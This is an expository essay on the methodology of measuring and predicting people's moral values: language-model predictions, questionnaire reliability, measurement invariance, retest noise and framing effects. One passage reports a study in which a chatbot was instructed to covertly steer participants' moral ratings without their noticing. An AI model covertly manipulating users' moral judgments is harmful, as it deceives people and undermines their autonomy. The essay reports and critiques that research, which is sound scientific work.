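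Accuracy can improve clearly when the target questions are close to what the person has already said. In the later version of Park and colleagues' study that Kinzinger and Hartmann cite, agents given both an interview and earlier survey answers reached 0.86 of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, while agents given only demographics reached 0.74.

Sorensen and colleagues used a measure that avoids some of this trouble. Their model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and they scored it on the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual answer. If a questionnaire raises that probability from 0.73 to 0.82, the score improves even though the predicted answer stays the same. They trained separate versions of the model with no information about the raters, with demographics, and with short descriptions of each rater's values, then compared them on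 new raters.

Demographics generally improved predictions by a small and statistically insignificant amount. The value descriptions contained more usable information than demographics in four of the five datasets with both. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of political opinions whose demographics include political affiliation. Predictions were generally best using both, so each contained information that the other lacked.

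However, these descriptions came from the same kind of ratings they were used to predict. People who had rated comments for hatefulness received descriptions such as "Profanity tolerance". In DICES, a dataset of toxicity ratings, the descriptions differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxicity overall, which could partly reflect a habit of using one end of a scale. The results are good evidence that someone's past ratings predict their next ones better than age or education does. Predicting ratings from a questionnaire about general moral concerns is harder, because the ratings answer a different kind of question.

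### Telling members of one group apart

Another test measures how well the predictions distinguish between people who share the same demographics. Researchers can compute the correlation between predictions and answers separately in each demographic group, or swap predictions within each group and see whether accuracy falls. A questionnaire that reveals only where people live fails this test because it can't distinguish between people who live in the same place.

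This test is harder with real data because hardly any two participants in the Megastudy will give the same answers to all 14 demographic questions. One solution is to predict both the questionnaire scores and the choices from demographics, subtract these predictions from the actual values, and check whether the remainders correlate.

Peng and colleagues instead measured how far apart the predictions were. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from full records differed on average by 0.132 from the demographics-only predictions, 0.175 from predictions made without any personal information, and 0.252 from people's real answers. They concluded that the model relies heavily on demographics and makes too little use of the rest of the record. That may be true, but the distances are weak evidence for it. The full record includes the 14 demographic answers, and the same language model produced all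 three sets of predictions. Noise in people's answers also keeps every prediction some distance from them. A model that used the whole record as well as possible might therefore still be closer to the demographics-only predictions than to the real answers. The rise in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 also shows that the model did learn something about individuals beyond their demographics.

In the European data, background and measured values together explain 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, so a model that always gave the average answer of people with the same profile would correlate with individuals' answers at √0.192, or 0.44. Suchecki and Florès found correlations of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Even the best possible prediction from the profile would leave about four fifths of the variance unexplained. Some of that is noise, but the rest must come from lasting differences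 between people that neither their demographics nor their values questionnaires captured.

Results may also vary by group. In the Megastudy, predictions were more accurate for participants with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. An average over all participants can therefore make a questionnaire look useful for groups in which it hardly works.

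### New people and new groups

The kidney classifier was tested on new pairs of patients, but the same people judged both the training pairs and the test pairs. This allows another error. Almost no two people will give identical answers to all 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so a flexible classifier can use the answers to identify the respondent. It can then learn that this person favours parents without learning any connection between a concern for care and a preference for parents.

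Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict how individual people had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, safety and sentiment, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. When they tested it on new texts, with raters it had seen in training, adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more, and once the model had the number, the demographics made no substantial difference.

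The gain from demographics was negligible for raters the model had never seen. To find out where the earlier gain had come from, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data with raters whose combination was common. Demographics helped most for raters with unique combinations and brought no consistent improvement for those with common ones. The model had mostly used the attributes to identify individual raters whose habits it had learned in training.

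The raters were all American, and they judged the politeness of emails, not moral dilemmas. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. But however often this happens, a questionnaire may appear to improve predictions only because its answers identify the respondent, unless the test includes people whose choices the model has never seen.

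A stricter test holds back a whole group, for example by training a classifier only on townspeople and testing it on villagers. If the questionnaire only reveals where people live, all the training forms look alike, so the classifier can only learn that people usually choose A. It will then predict correctly for 30% of the villagers. A classifier trained on the value questionnaire will predict correctly for 90% of them, because the value leads to the same choices in both places.

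If the classifier passes this test, it did more than recognise a group, but it may have detected some other trait common to both groups, such as a wish to seem kind, instead of the value. Failure is harder to interpret, because the villagers may hold the same value but weigh it differently against their other concerns, or the questionnaire may measure something different in the village than in town.

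### Whether a question measures the same thing in both groups

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. The usual way to check it starts from a simple model of an answer:

answer = a + b × value + noise.

Here b is how steeply answers rise with the value, and a is the level they start from. Researchers test for invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in each group. Weak invariance means that b is also the same, so a one-point difference in the value shifts answers equally in every group. Strong invariance means that a is the same too. Researchers need strong invariance to compare the groups' average scores, because only then do people from different groups who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average.

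Suppose townspeople and villagers care equally about suffering, but villagers think it rude to call anyone's suffering irrelevant, so they answer each of the six care items one point higher. Their care scores would then be six points higher. In the earlier example, each point added 0.1 to the weight a person puts on a patient's child, so the model would add 0.6 to every villager's weight, when the average person's weight is only 0.5. The faulty items might even improve the model's accuracy, because villagers' distinctive answers help identify them.

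The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has done badly in such checks. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a short Dutch version to 1,496 students. The answers did not fit the five foundations, and the questionnaire did not reach even weak invariance between men and women. Men and women could therefore score differently on this version because they use the questions differently. This is a problem for using it to predict answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which also tend to differ between men and women.

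Comparisons between countries run into similar problems. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* cites a 2020 finding by Iurino and Saucier that the Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not converge well across 27 countries. The same paper reports that a different moral survey, given to health professionals in California, urban France and urban China, reached only configural invariance. Respondents may have understood the wording differently or felt different pressure to give acceptable answers. The Californians also answered only online, while some of the French and Chinese respondents used paper, so the apparent national differences are confounded with survey format.

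A revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, may do better. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people, including for measurement invariance. It was published before the results, so it can't show whether the revision has solved the problem.

### Removing too much

A researcher who credits a questionnaire only with the accuracy it adds beyond demographics makes the opposite error and underestimates what values contribute. In the invented case, the value questionnaire raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, while knowing only where people live raises it to 70%. This rule credits the questionnaire with 20 points instead of 40, even though townspeople and villagers differ only because more townspeople hold the value. It would also discount Maria's concern for parents to the extent that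 other members of her church share it.

We can also reverse the comparison and ask what demographics add to the questionnaire. In this example they add nothing, because once we know whether someone holds the value, knowing where they live does not improve the prediction. We would expect this if where people live affects their choices only through the value. But we would see the same pattern if the questionnaire had measured a belief about transplants that is more common among townspeople, so the reversed comparison cannot show on its own that the questionnaire measured the value.

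Sorensen and colleagues found real data in which values and groups overlap almost completely. They clustered OpinionQA respondents by their value descriptions, without using demographics. One cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and another mostly of liberals. Controlling for political ideology would remove much of what the descriptions had captured, but this wouldn't mean that conservatives have no values and only imitate each other. When they did the same with the toxicity ratings in DICES, the demographic groups were spread almost evenly across the clusters, so controlling for demographics would have removed very little.

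The error is especially likely when the demographics include things people choose because of their values. The 14 demographic answers in the Megastudy include political party, political ideology, religion and religious attendance. Someone may have joined a party because of her values, in which case her membership partly reflects them. The demographics-only score of 0.746 therefore already reflects some information about values. Orlikowski and colleagues used only age, gender, race and education, so their baseline is less mixed with values but also weaker.

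Suchecki and Florès divided the shared credit with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the predictors in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Personal values account for about a third of what the profiles predict in real people's answers, or roughly 6% of the total variance, so a values questionnaire adds modestly to background facts. In the language models' answers, values account for more than half of the predictable part for Gemini and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers apparently reflect stereotypes about people with certain values as well as about demographic groups. The decomposition does not establish causation. In the invented case, it would assign 30 of the 40 points to the value and 10 to the place of residence, even though where people live affects their choices only through the value.

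Information about a group can also help to infer an individual's values. An early example is the Moral Machine model that Kim and colleagues built in 2018. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents, who had each made 13 decisions, and treated each sample as one group. The model learned from each person's first eight decisions and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the samples grew, although it had only eight decisions from each person. The model also learned which concerns go together, so someone's choices about infants could inform its estimate of how much they care about pregnant women.

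For a single weight, the logic comes down to a compromise between the person and the group:

estimate = group average + k × (personal estimate − group average), with k = V(people) / (V(people) + V(error)).

V(people) is how much the true weights vary from person to person, and V(error) is how uncertain the estimate from one person's own choices is. Suppose the average weight on a patient's child is 0.5, and Maria's eight choices alone give an estimate of 1.5. If V(people) is 0.25 and V(error) is 0.75, then k is 0.25 and the model estimates her weight at 0.75, much closer to the group average than to the estimate from her own choices. If more choices from Maria reduced V(error) to 0.05 without changing the 1.5, k would rise to 0.83 and the model's estimate to 1.33. So if Maria does have an unusually strong concern for parents, the model's estimate after eight choices would still be close to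 average, and only more answers from her could correct it.

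## Whether people give the same moral answer twice

Suppose Maria is asked which of two patients should get a kidney, and she picks the one with two children. A week later she sees the same pair and picks the other patient. She may care about parents as much as before and have found the choice close both times. She may have changed her mind. Or she may have had no opinion on either day and picked someone because the form required it.

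It takes more than two answers to tell these explanations apart. If Maria has a stable value and a noisy way of deciding, most of her answers will favour the parent, with the exceptions scattered throughout. If she changed her mind, she will give one answer for a while and then switch to the other. If she has no opinion, she will choose each patient about half the time, in no particular order.

A third answer helps show whether people have changed their minds for good. Suppose Maria always has an 86% chance of choosing the parent. If her first two answers match, there is a 16% chance that her third will differ. If her first two answers differ, there is a 50% chance that she will change again on the third. Someone who has changed her mind for good won't change back, and someone who answers at random changes half the time, whatever she did before. So when people who changed once are more likely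 than others to change again, lasting changes of mind are a poor explanation for most of the changes.

Noise also makes people contradict themselves surprisingly often. Under the logistic rule, Maria has an 86% chance of choosing A when its utility is about 1.8 higher than B's. Two of her answers match if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. She will therefore contradict herself on nearly a quarter of retests even if her utilities never change. If the difference in utility were 4, her answers would match 96% of the time, and if it were 1, only 61% of the time. How consistent she appears therefore depends on which pair of patients she is comparing, even when her values stay the same.

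### The same six pairs for two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people give the same answer twice by repeating questions over ten sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients. They recruited 30 people for the first kidney study and 82 for the second, and based their results on the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. To make participants less likely to recognise a pair, they shuffled the order of the features and which patient was on the left. The shuffling also helps detect anyone who always picks the patient on the left, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

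Three of the six pairs were easy, with over 99% of choices in them going to the same patient. The other three divided people in the second study. Stability in the table is the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their more frequent choice, averaged over participants.

| Pair in the second study | Share of all choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
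| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

This measure makes people look more consistent than a retest does. Someone with 86% stability would give two matching answers only about 76% of the time, as in Maria's case. Stability also can't fall below 50%, and a person who tossed a coin at all twenty showings would score about 59% on average.

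The second contested pair is the most informative. The group split almost evenly, so if everyone had been guessing, stability would have been near 59%. It was 86%. Most participants must have had a lasting leaning, and they leaned in opposite directions. Some individuals did score as low as 50% on a contested pair, though, and only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six. (In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be contested really divided people, and stability on that one was 89.7%.)

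Accidental selections explain little of the inconsistency. In the second study, people confirmed each choice in a separate window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, because on each contested pair people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On the evenly split pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The difficulty of keeping many differences between patients in mind can't alone explain the inconsistency, because the patients in one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features.

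The best predictor of whether people changed their answers was how close the choice was for them. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's choices and used them to score both patients in a pair. On the contested pairs, stability rose with the gap between the scores (r = 0.43), as the logistic rule implies. But the weights were fitted partly to the repeated pairs, so part of the link may be circular, because a person who wavers on a pair will tend to get weights that give its two patients similar scores.

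A larger study by the same group, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that did not repeat. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. People still changed their answers more often on pairs where the two options were close according to their weights. Depending on the pair, they changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time.

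Maria answers easy pairs consistently, but nearly everyone gives the same answers, so they are little help in fitting a preference model to her in particular. Her answers to close calls would show how she trades children against years of life, but she is least likely to repeat those.

### A different model every session

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while two models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Taken at face value, a person's judgments in one session were only slightly more similar to their own in another session than to someone else's.

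The comparison understates the difference. The researchers fitted each model for the comparison between people to all of a person's sessions, but each model for the comparison within a person to only one session, and a model fitted to fewer answers is less exact. To measure this effect, they simulated a participant who follows a fixed list of rules without mistakes. Models of this participant's different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between Maria's Tuesday and Thursday models could therefore come from fitting them to too few answers.

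Boerstler and colleagues interpret the remaining gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people change how they decide. They may be right, but their simulated participant chooses without noise. Someone with fixed weights whose answers vary when the options are close would also produce session models that agree less than 88.6% of the time. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated person whose weights never change and who chooses by the logistic rule.

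The timing of the disagreement is better evidence of drift. If people had fixed weights and constant noise, two sessions a week apart should agree as well as two sessions a day apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between models fitted to different sessions fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). For the 153 people whose answers and models were both less stable than the median, predictions also became less accurate as more questions passed since training. This held for three of the four sessions used for training. So some of the change seems to be drift, although it was small for most people.

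Participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. If Maria was tired, a model of her values should use her early answers, but if she was working out what mattered to her, it should use her late ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choice data alone can't show which explanation is right, however long researchers collect it.

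### Whether people change their minds for reasons

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked directly for reasons why people's moral answers change. They gave 288 people, most of them in Britain, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Participants rated whether the character should cause one death to save five people, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not). They changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise.

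The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.66 across the six dilemmas, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74. That is close to the 0.612 that Ahn and colleagues found for single questions in an ordinary survey, so answers to moral dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. About half of the ratings changed. Fourteen percent crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between saying the act should go ahead and saying it should not. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points, so few of them can have been small shifts across the midpoint.

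Most of the reversals were spread across many participants. 54% reversed themselves at least once, usually on one or two dilemmas. Some studies classify people as utilitarian based on a single dilemma. On these figures, about one person in seven would get the opposite label if tested again a week later.

A third wave, again about a week later, brought back 241 of the participants. People who had reversed their answers between the first two waves had almost five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Noise would produce this pattern, as in the example of Maria's three answers. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new answers should have lasted.

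Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran two other tests. People who score high on open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking or resistance to tempting wrong answers should revise their views for reasons more often, but these scores predicted changes weakly or not at all. The scale for enjoyment of thinking was unreliable in this sample, so its result is weak evidence. When asked, nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, and 16% said that they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. That 16% produced about 17% of the changes in rating between the first two waves, so they changed their ratings about as often as everybody else.

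People are often wrong about why they judge as they do, and their answers to six far-fetched stories about killing may be weak evidence of how they revise views that matter in their lives. Some of the changes may well have been reasoned, but a researcher who knows only that someone changed their answer to a dilemma should probably guess that the new answer won't last.

### How noise hides a connection

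The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is used to predict the choice, is also noisy. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two published sets of retest correlations for it, from Graham and colleagues (2011) and Curry and colleagues (2019).

| Concern | Graham and colleagues | Curry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
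| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Textbooks often treat a retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate, which makes the care score reliable in the first set and poor in the second. Care and fairness, the two concerns most relevant to kidney patients, show the largest gaps. These gaps could appear even if the questionnaire worked equally well in both samples, because a retest correlation is the share of variance that is stable, and so depends on how much people differ as well as on how noisy their answers are. If stable differences have a variance of 7 and noise has a variance of 3, the correlation is 0.70. In a more uniform group, where the stable variance is only 3, the same noise gives 0.50. A longer wait between the two tests could also lower the correlation.

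Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Random error widens the spread of the questionnaire scores and of the dilemma answers without making them move together any more than before. If the errors are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the choices).

Under the attenuation formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Retest correlations can serve as the reliabilities. If these are 0.70 for the questionnaire and 0.66 for the answer to a dilemma, the observed correlation could not exceed √(0.70 × 0.66), or about 0.68, even if people's care completely determined their stable view of the dilemma. A true correlation of 0.50 would be observed as 0.34.

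Researchers can divide an observed correlation by the cap to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is only as accurate as the reliabilities used to calculate the cap. Suppose care scores correlate at 0.29 with answers to a dilemma, and those answers have a reliability of 0.66. If the care scores have a reliability of 0.71, the estimated true correlation is 0.42. If their reliability is 0.51, the estimate rises to 0.50. Researchers who ask each question only once have to take a reliability from another source, as Ahn and colleagues did for the Megastudy.

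The errors may also be related. If Maria fills in the questionnaire and judges the patients in one sitting, a passing wish to seem kind may affect both. That would raise the observed correlation, and the correction would then inflate it further. Putting a week between the questionnaire and the choices would stop moods that last an hour from affecting both, but not influences that last for years.

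### Other things that stay the same

A high retest correlation rules out passing moods and random guessing, but it doesn't rule out most rival explanations. Sex, birthplace and religious upbringing are about as stable as anything a survey can record, and a questionnaire that measured only which town people live in would get nearly perfect retest results. A lasting habit of using the top end of scales would also make a care score look reliable, whatever the person cares about.

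Personality is another possible explanation for consistent moral answers. In *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, Bollich, Hill and colleagues (2016) used data from the 1960s on male Harvard students. In their first and final years, the students read 16 scenarios that set loyalty to a friend against the rules, such as whether to report a friend caught cheating in an exam. Their decisions in the two years correlated at 0.53, while their personality traits were more stable, at about 0.70.

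One of the traits was conscientiousness, which the researchers measured partly by having students rate their own neatness, dependability and initiative. Students who were more conscientious in their first year sided with the friend less often in their last year (r = −0.31). This trait is stable and predicts moral choices years ahead, yet few people would call neatness one of their moral values. Conscientious people may also respect rules more, in which case the trait would partly reflect a value, but its stability and predictive power can't establish that.

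The same study also shows that a moderate retest correlation doesn't prove people lack values, since their values may have changed between the tests. Bollich and colleagues used a statistical model that separates much of the measurement noise from the underlying tendency, so a correlation of 0.53 suggests that students really did change relative to one another over four years. On average, they also moved towards helping the friend between the ages of 18 and 22. The correlation doesn't measure this average shift, and would still be 1 if every student had moved by the same amount.

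### Changes that last

People sometimes change their moral judgments for reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people revised a judgment after hearing a strong argument against it, or after noticing that it conflicted with a principle they held. If Maria learns that the childless patient is raising two nephews, she may change her answer and give him the kidney because she still cares about dependants as much as she did before. If she decides after a month's thought that parents shouldn't have priority at all, her value has changed too, and she would stand by the later answer.

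A reasoned change in moral judgment should last, but other changes can last too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each wrong, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the wrong again. For four of the wrongs, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs.

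Participants' ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the wrongs it had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at follow-up. When it argued for judging acts more strictly, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only 26 people had given any rating low enough for this analysis. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had not noticed the steering.

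The chatbot's immediate effect on ratings looks real, but its lasting effect is much less certain. The chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, and noisy extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. A very high rating probably contains an upward error that won't be there next time. To account for this, Teng and colleagues compared steered ratings with ratings from the small-talk condition that had started on the same side of the scale. Over five minutes, only the steered ratings changed, but by the two-week follow-up the high ratings in the small-talk condition had fallen too. Comparing how far each matched set had moved from its first ratings by then would settle the matter, but Teng and colleagues don't report this.

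The small talk is also a weak control because it wasn't about the wrongs. Discussing the manager and his relative for five minutes might soften a strong opinion whichever side the chatbot took. A better control would be a conversation about the same case with no instruction to steer, or with an instruction to push the rating further from the middle. The word "values" in the title is too broad for what the study measured. Participants rated the same eight cases each time, so we don't know whether their judgments of other cases changed. Their views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved moved slightly after the conversations, but two weeks later there was no overall effect.

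If the effect does last, though, it complicates using repeated questions to find out what people value. Maria would consistently give one answer before such a conversation and the other after it, just as if she had thought the matter through. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to tell her what the chatbot was instructed to do, then ask whether she still stands by her new answer.

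## How wording and question format imitate values

Maria might give the same answer every week because she reads the same words every week. Asking her again reduces the influence of a passing mood, but the description of the patients, the structure of the choice and the answer scale stay the same. Her reaction to any of these can be stable and personal, so it can look like a value in the data. To detect such a reaction, researchers have to change how they ask the question without changing what it is about.

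### One outcome, two descriptions

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with only 22% of those who read about deaths. Psychologists call this a valence framing effect, because one description is positive and the other negative.

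McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 such experiments with 49,564 participants. In studies that gave each description to a different group, the groups' answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. With a gap of that size, a random member of one group would score higher than a random member of the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and many results lay at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for the missing ones, which reduced the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations, or about 56%. This correction is rough because it assumes a complete set of results would be spread evenly around the average.

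About 85% of the measured effects came from the disease problem or an adapted version of it, so we know much less about how wording affects a choice between kidney patients. The average effect was smaller in scenarios where no lives were at stake (0.43, compared with 0.51), but that difference could be due to chance.

The word used to ask for a moral judgment can affect the answer. In *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara and colleagues, 2010), participants were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. These words differ in meaning, so Maria can consistently think that a lie is wrong without thinking that anyone should forbid it. Yet researchers often treat such terms as synonyms, as *It's not right but it's permitted* points out. A model trained on what Maria calls wrong could then mispredict what she would forbid, even though her values are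 the same.

### Whose answers moved

Each person in the disease study read only one description, so we can't tell from the gap between 72% and 22% choosing the certain programme how many people the wording would have moved. Suppose everyone had answered both versions and the totals had stayed the same. If everyone who chose the certain programme in the deaths version also chose it in the lives-saved version, 50% of people would have changed their answer, which is the minimum. If no one chose it in both versions, 72% would have changed in one direction and 22% in the other, a total of 94%. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier estimate that framing leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged, because it was calculated by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's.

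In a within-person design, the same people judge both versions, so researchers can see whose judgments change and in which direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect this way and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such studies are still uncommon. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles on valence framing that had within-person data, compared with 86 that used separate groups.

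The within-person studies had an average effect of 0.67, which is not directly comparable to the between-group figure of 0.50 because the within-person figure is divided by the standard deviation of people's changes and the between-group figure by the standard deviation of their answers. Suppose a new description raises ratings by an average of 10 points, and ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The between-group effect is 0.50. If people's two ratings correlate at 0.7, their changes have a standard deviation of about 15.5, so the same 10 points give a within-person effect of 0.65.

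A within-person study also has to allow for people who would have changed their answer anyway. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of cases that differed only in details the researchers considered morally irrelevant. Participants gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. The details may not explain all of these differences, because when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their sacrificial dilemmas a week later with only the names changed, about half of the ratings changed too. The studies differ in too many ways to subtract one figure from the other. To measure the effect of the details, a study would need some participants to rate exactly the same case twice.

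How much framing matters for a model of Maria depends on whether it shifts everyone's ratings equally. If a description that mentions deaths raises everyone's rating by 8 points on a 100-point scale, the item mean rises by 8 and the differences between people stay the same. But if it raises Maria's rating by 20 while the average still rises by 8, her rating ends up 12 points further above the item mean than it would otherwise be. If researchers always use that description, the extra 12 points will recur on every retest and count as person-by-item signal, just as the effect of a value would. If the questionnaire also uses negative wording, her sensitivity to such wording could raise her care score too, making that score and her rating look connected. The same thing could happen when people rate how harmful a chatbot's answers are.

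Asking the same question in two wordings can separate sensitivity to wording from a concern that doesn't depend on it. Half of the participants would see the same wording twice and the other half would see both wordings, with the same interval in between. Suppose the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.66 when the wording stays the same and at 0.50 when it changes. If the spread of ratings is similar throughout, about three quarters of the stable variation between people remains when the wording changes. A model trained on one wording should also be tested on the other, because the correlation can stay high even if rewording shifts everyone's answers equally.

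Some effects of wording won't show up in a choice between two patients. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing may affect how strongly people hold a moral intuition even if it rarely changes which intuition they have. Maria might choose the parent under both descriptions but find the choice obvious under one and difficult under the other.

### No opinion, or one formed on the spot

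Wording should have the most influence on people who have no view of their own. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many American voters' answers to policy questions changed between surveys as if at random, and he argued that these people had no real opinion, only "non-attitudes". If Maria has no real opinion either, a phrase such as "400 people will die" might decide her answer because she has nothing else to base it on.

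Framing also affects people who say they have an opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on familiar moral dilemmas and found that the effects of wording and order were no smaller for those who reported a stable opinion beforehand, or for those who said they had expertise on the issues in question. These philosophers may have overestimated how settled their views were, but the results are hard to explain if framing only affects people who have never thought about the question.

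The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that when people construct a preference on the spot, how they are asked affects which preference they form. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. One explanation is that people care about both the odds and the money in each task, but give more weight to the odds when they choose and more weight to the money when they name a price.

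Moral judgments can reverse in the same way. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) asked people to judge two ways of sacrificing one person: killing the victim directly to save many people, or indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the cases separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them together. This happened even when the same people judged the cases both ways. Perhaps the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with.

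People answering at random would not reverse their judgments in a consistent direction, so non-attitudes alone can't explain the reversals. If Maria constructs her preferences, she may have lasting concerns about killing and about saving lives without a fixed ranking of the two cases. The imaginary kidney study also mixes the two formats, because people rate one consideration at a time in the questionnaire but compare two patients in the dilemmas. A weak connection between their ratings and choices could come from this change of format even if the same concerns influence both.

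### When the greater good always means acting

In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Cost–benefit reasoning, which here means comparing the number of deaths, favours pushing him, while the rule against killing forbids it. But pushing him also means acting, and following the rule means doing nothing. People who prefer to act in a crisis will therefore look like believers in the greater good, and people reluctant to intervene like believers in rules.

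Crone and Laham raised this problem in *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences?* (2017), which Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, cite for the point that standard dilemmas confound the two. A little algebra shows why asking more standard dilemmas doesn't help. Let c be how much a person favours the cost–benefit option because of its consequences, and a be how much they favour acting over not acting. Under the logistic rule, the utility of the cost–benefit option minus the utility of the alternative is

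c + a, when the cost–benefit option is to act;

c − a, when the rule requires action.

Suppose Maria has c = 0 and a = 1, so she prefers to act whatever the consequences. Tom has c = 1 and a = 0, so he cares only about the consequences. In standard dilemmas, the difference in utility is 1 for both of them, and both choose the cost–benefit option 73% of the time. The data identify only the sum of c and a, however many of these dilemmas they answer. In dilemmas where the rule requires action, Tom still chooses the cost–benefit option 73% of the time, but Maria chooses it 27% of the time. With both kinds of dilemma, adding the two utility differences and halving the result gives c, while subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives a.

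Cheung and colleagues wrote three dilemmas of each kind. In one standard dilemma, a soldier in the Second World War must decide whether to attack an enemy outpost, which would probably harm civilians but might shorten the war. In one reversed dilemma, a surgeon with a single donor heart must decide whether to follow the waiting list and give it to an older patient. The cost–benefit option is not to follow the list and to give the heart to a younger patient with a better chance of survival.

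The researchers analysed the answers of 380 people who had each read one dilemma of each kind and completed the sacrificial harm part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures how willing people are to accept harm for a greater benefit. People who scored higher on this scale were more likely to choose the cost–benefit option in both the standard dilemmas (coefficient 0.60) and the reversed ones (0.52), where that option meant not acting. If high scorers simply liked to act, they should have been less likely to choose it in the reversed dilemmas. People who scored higher on a measure of belief in moral rules were less likely to choose the cost–benefit option in both kinds (−0.55 and −0.42). So a liking for action explains very little of the link between these two scales and people's choices.

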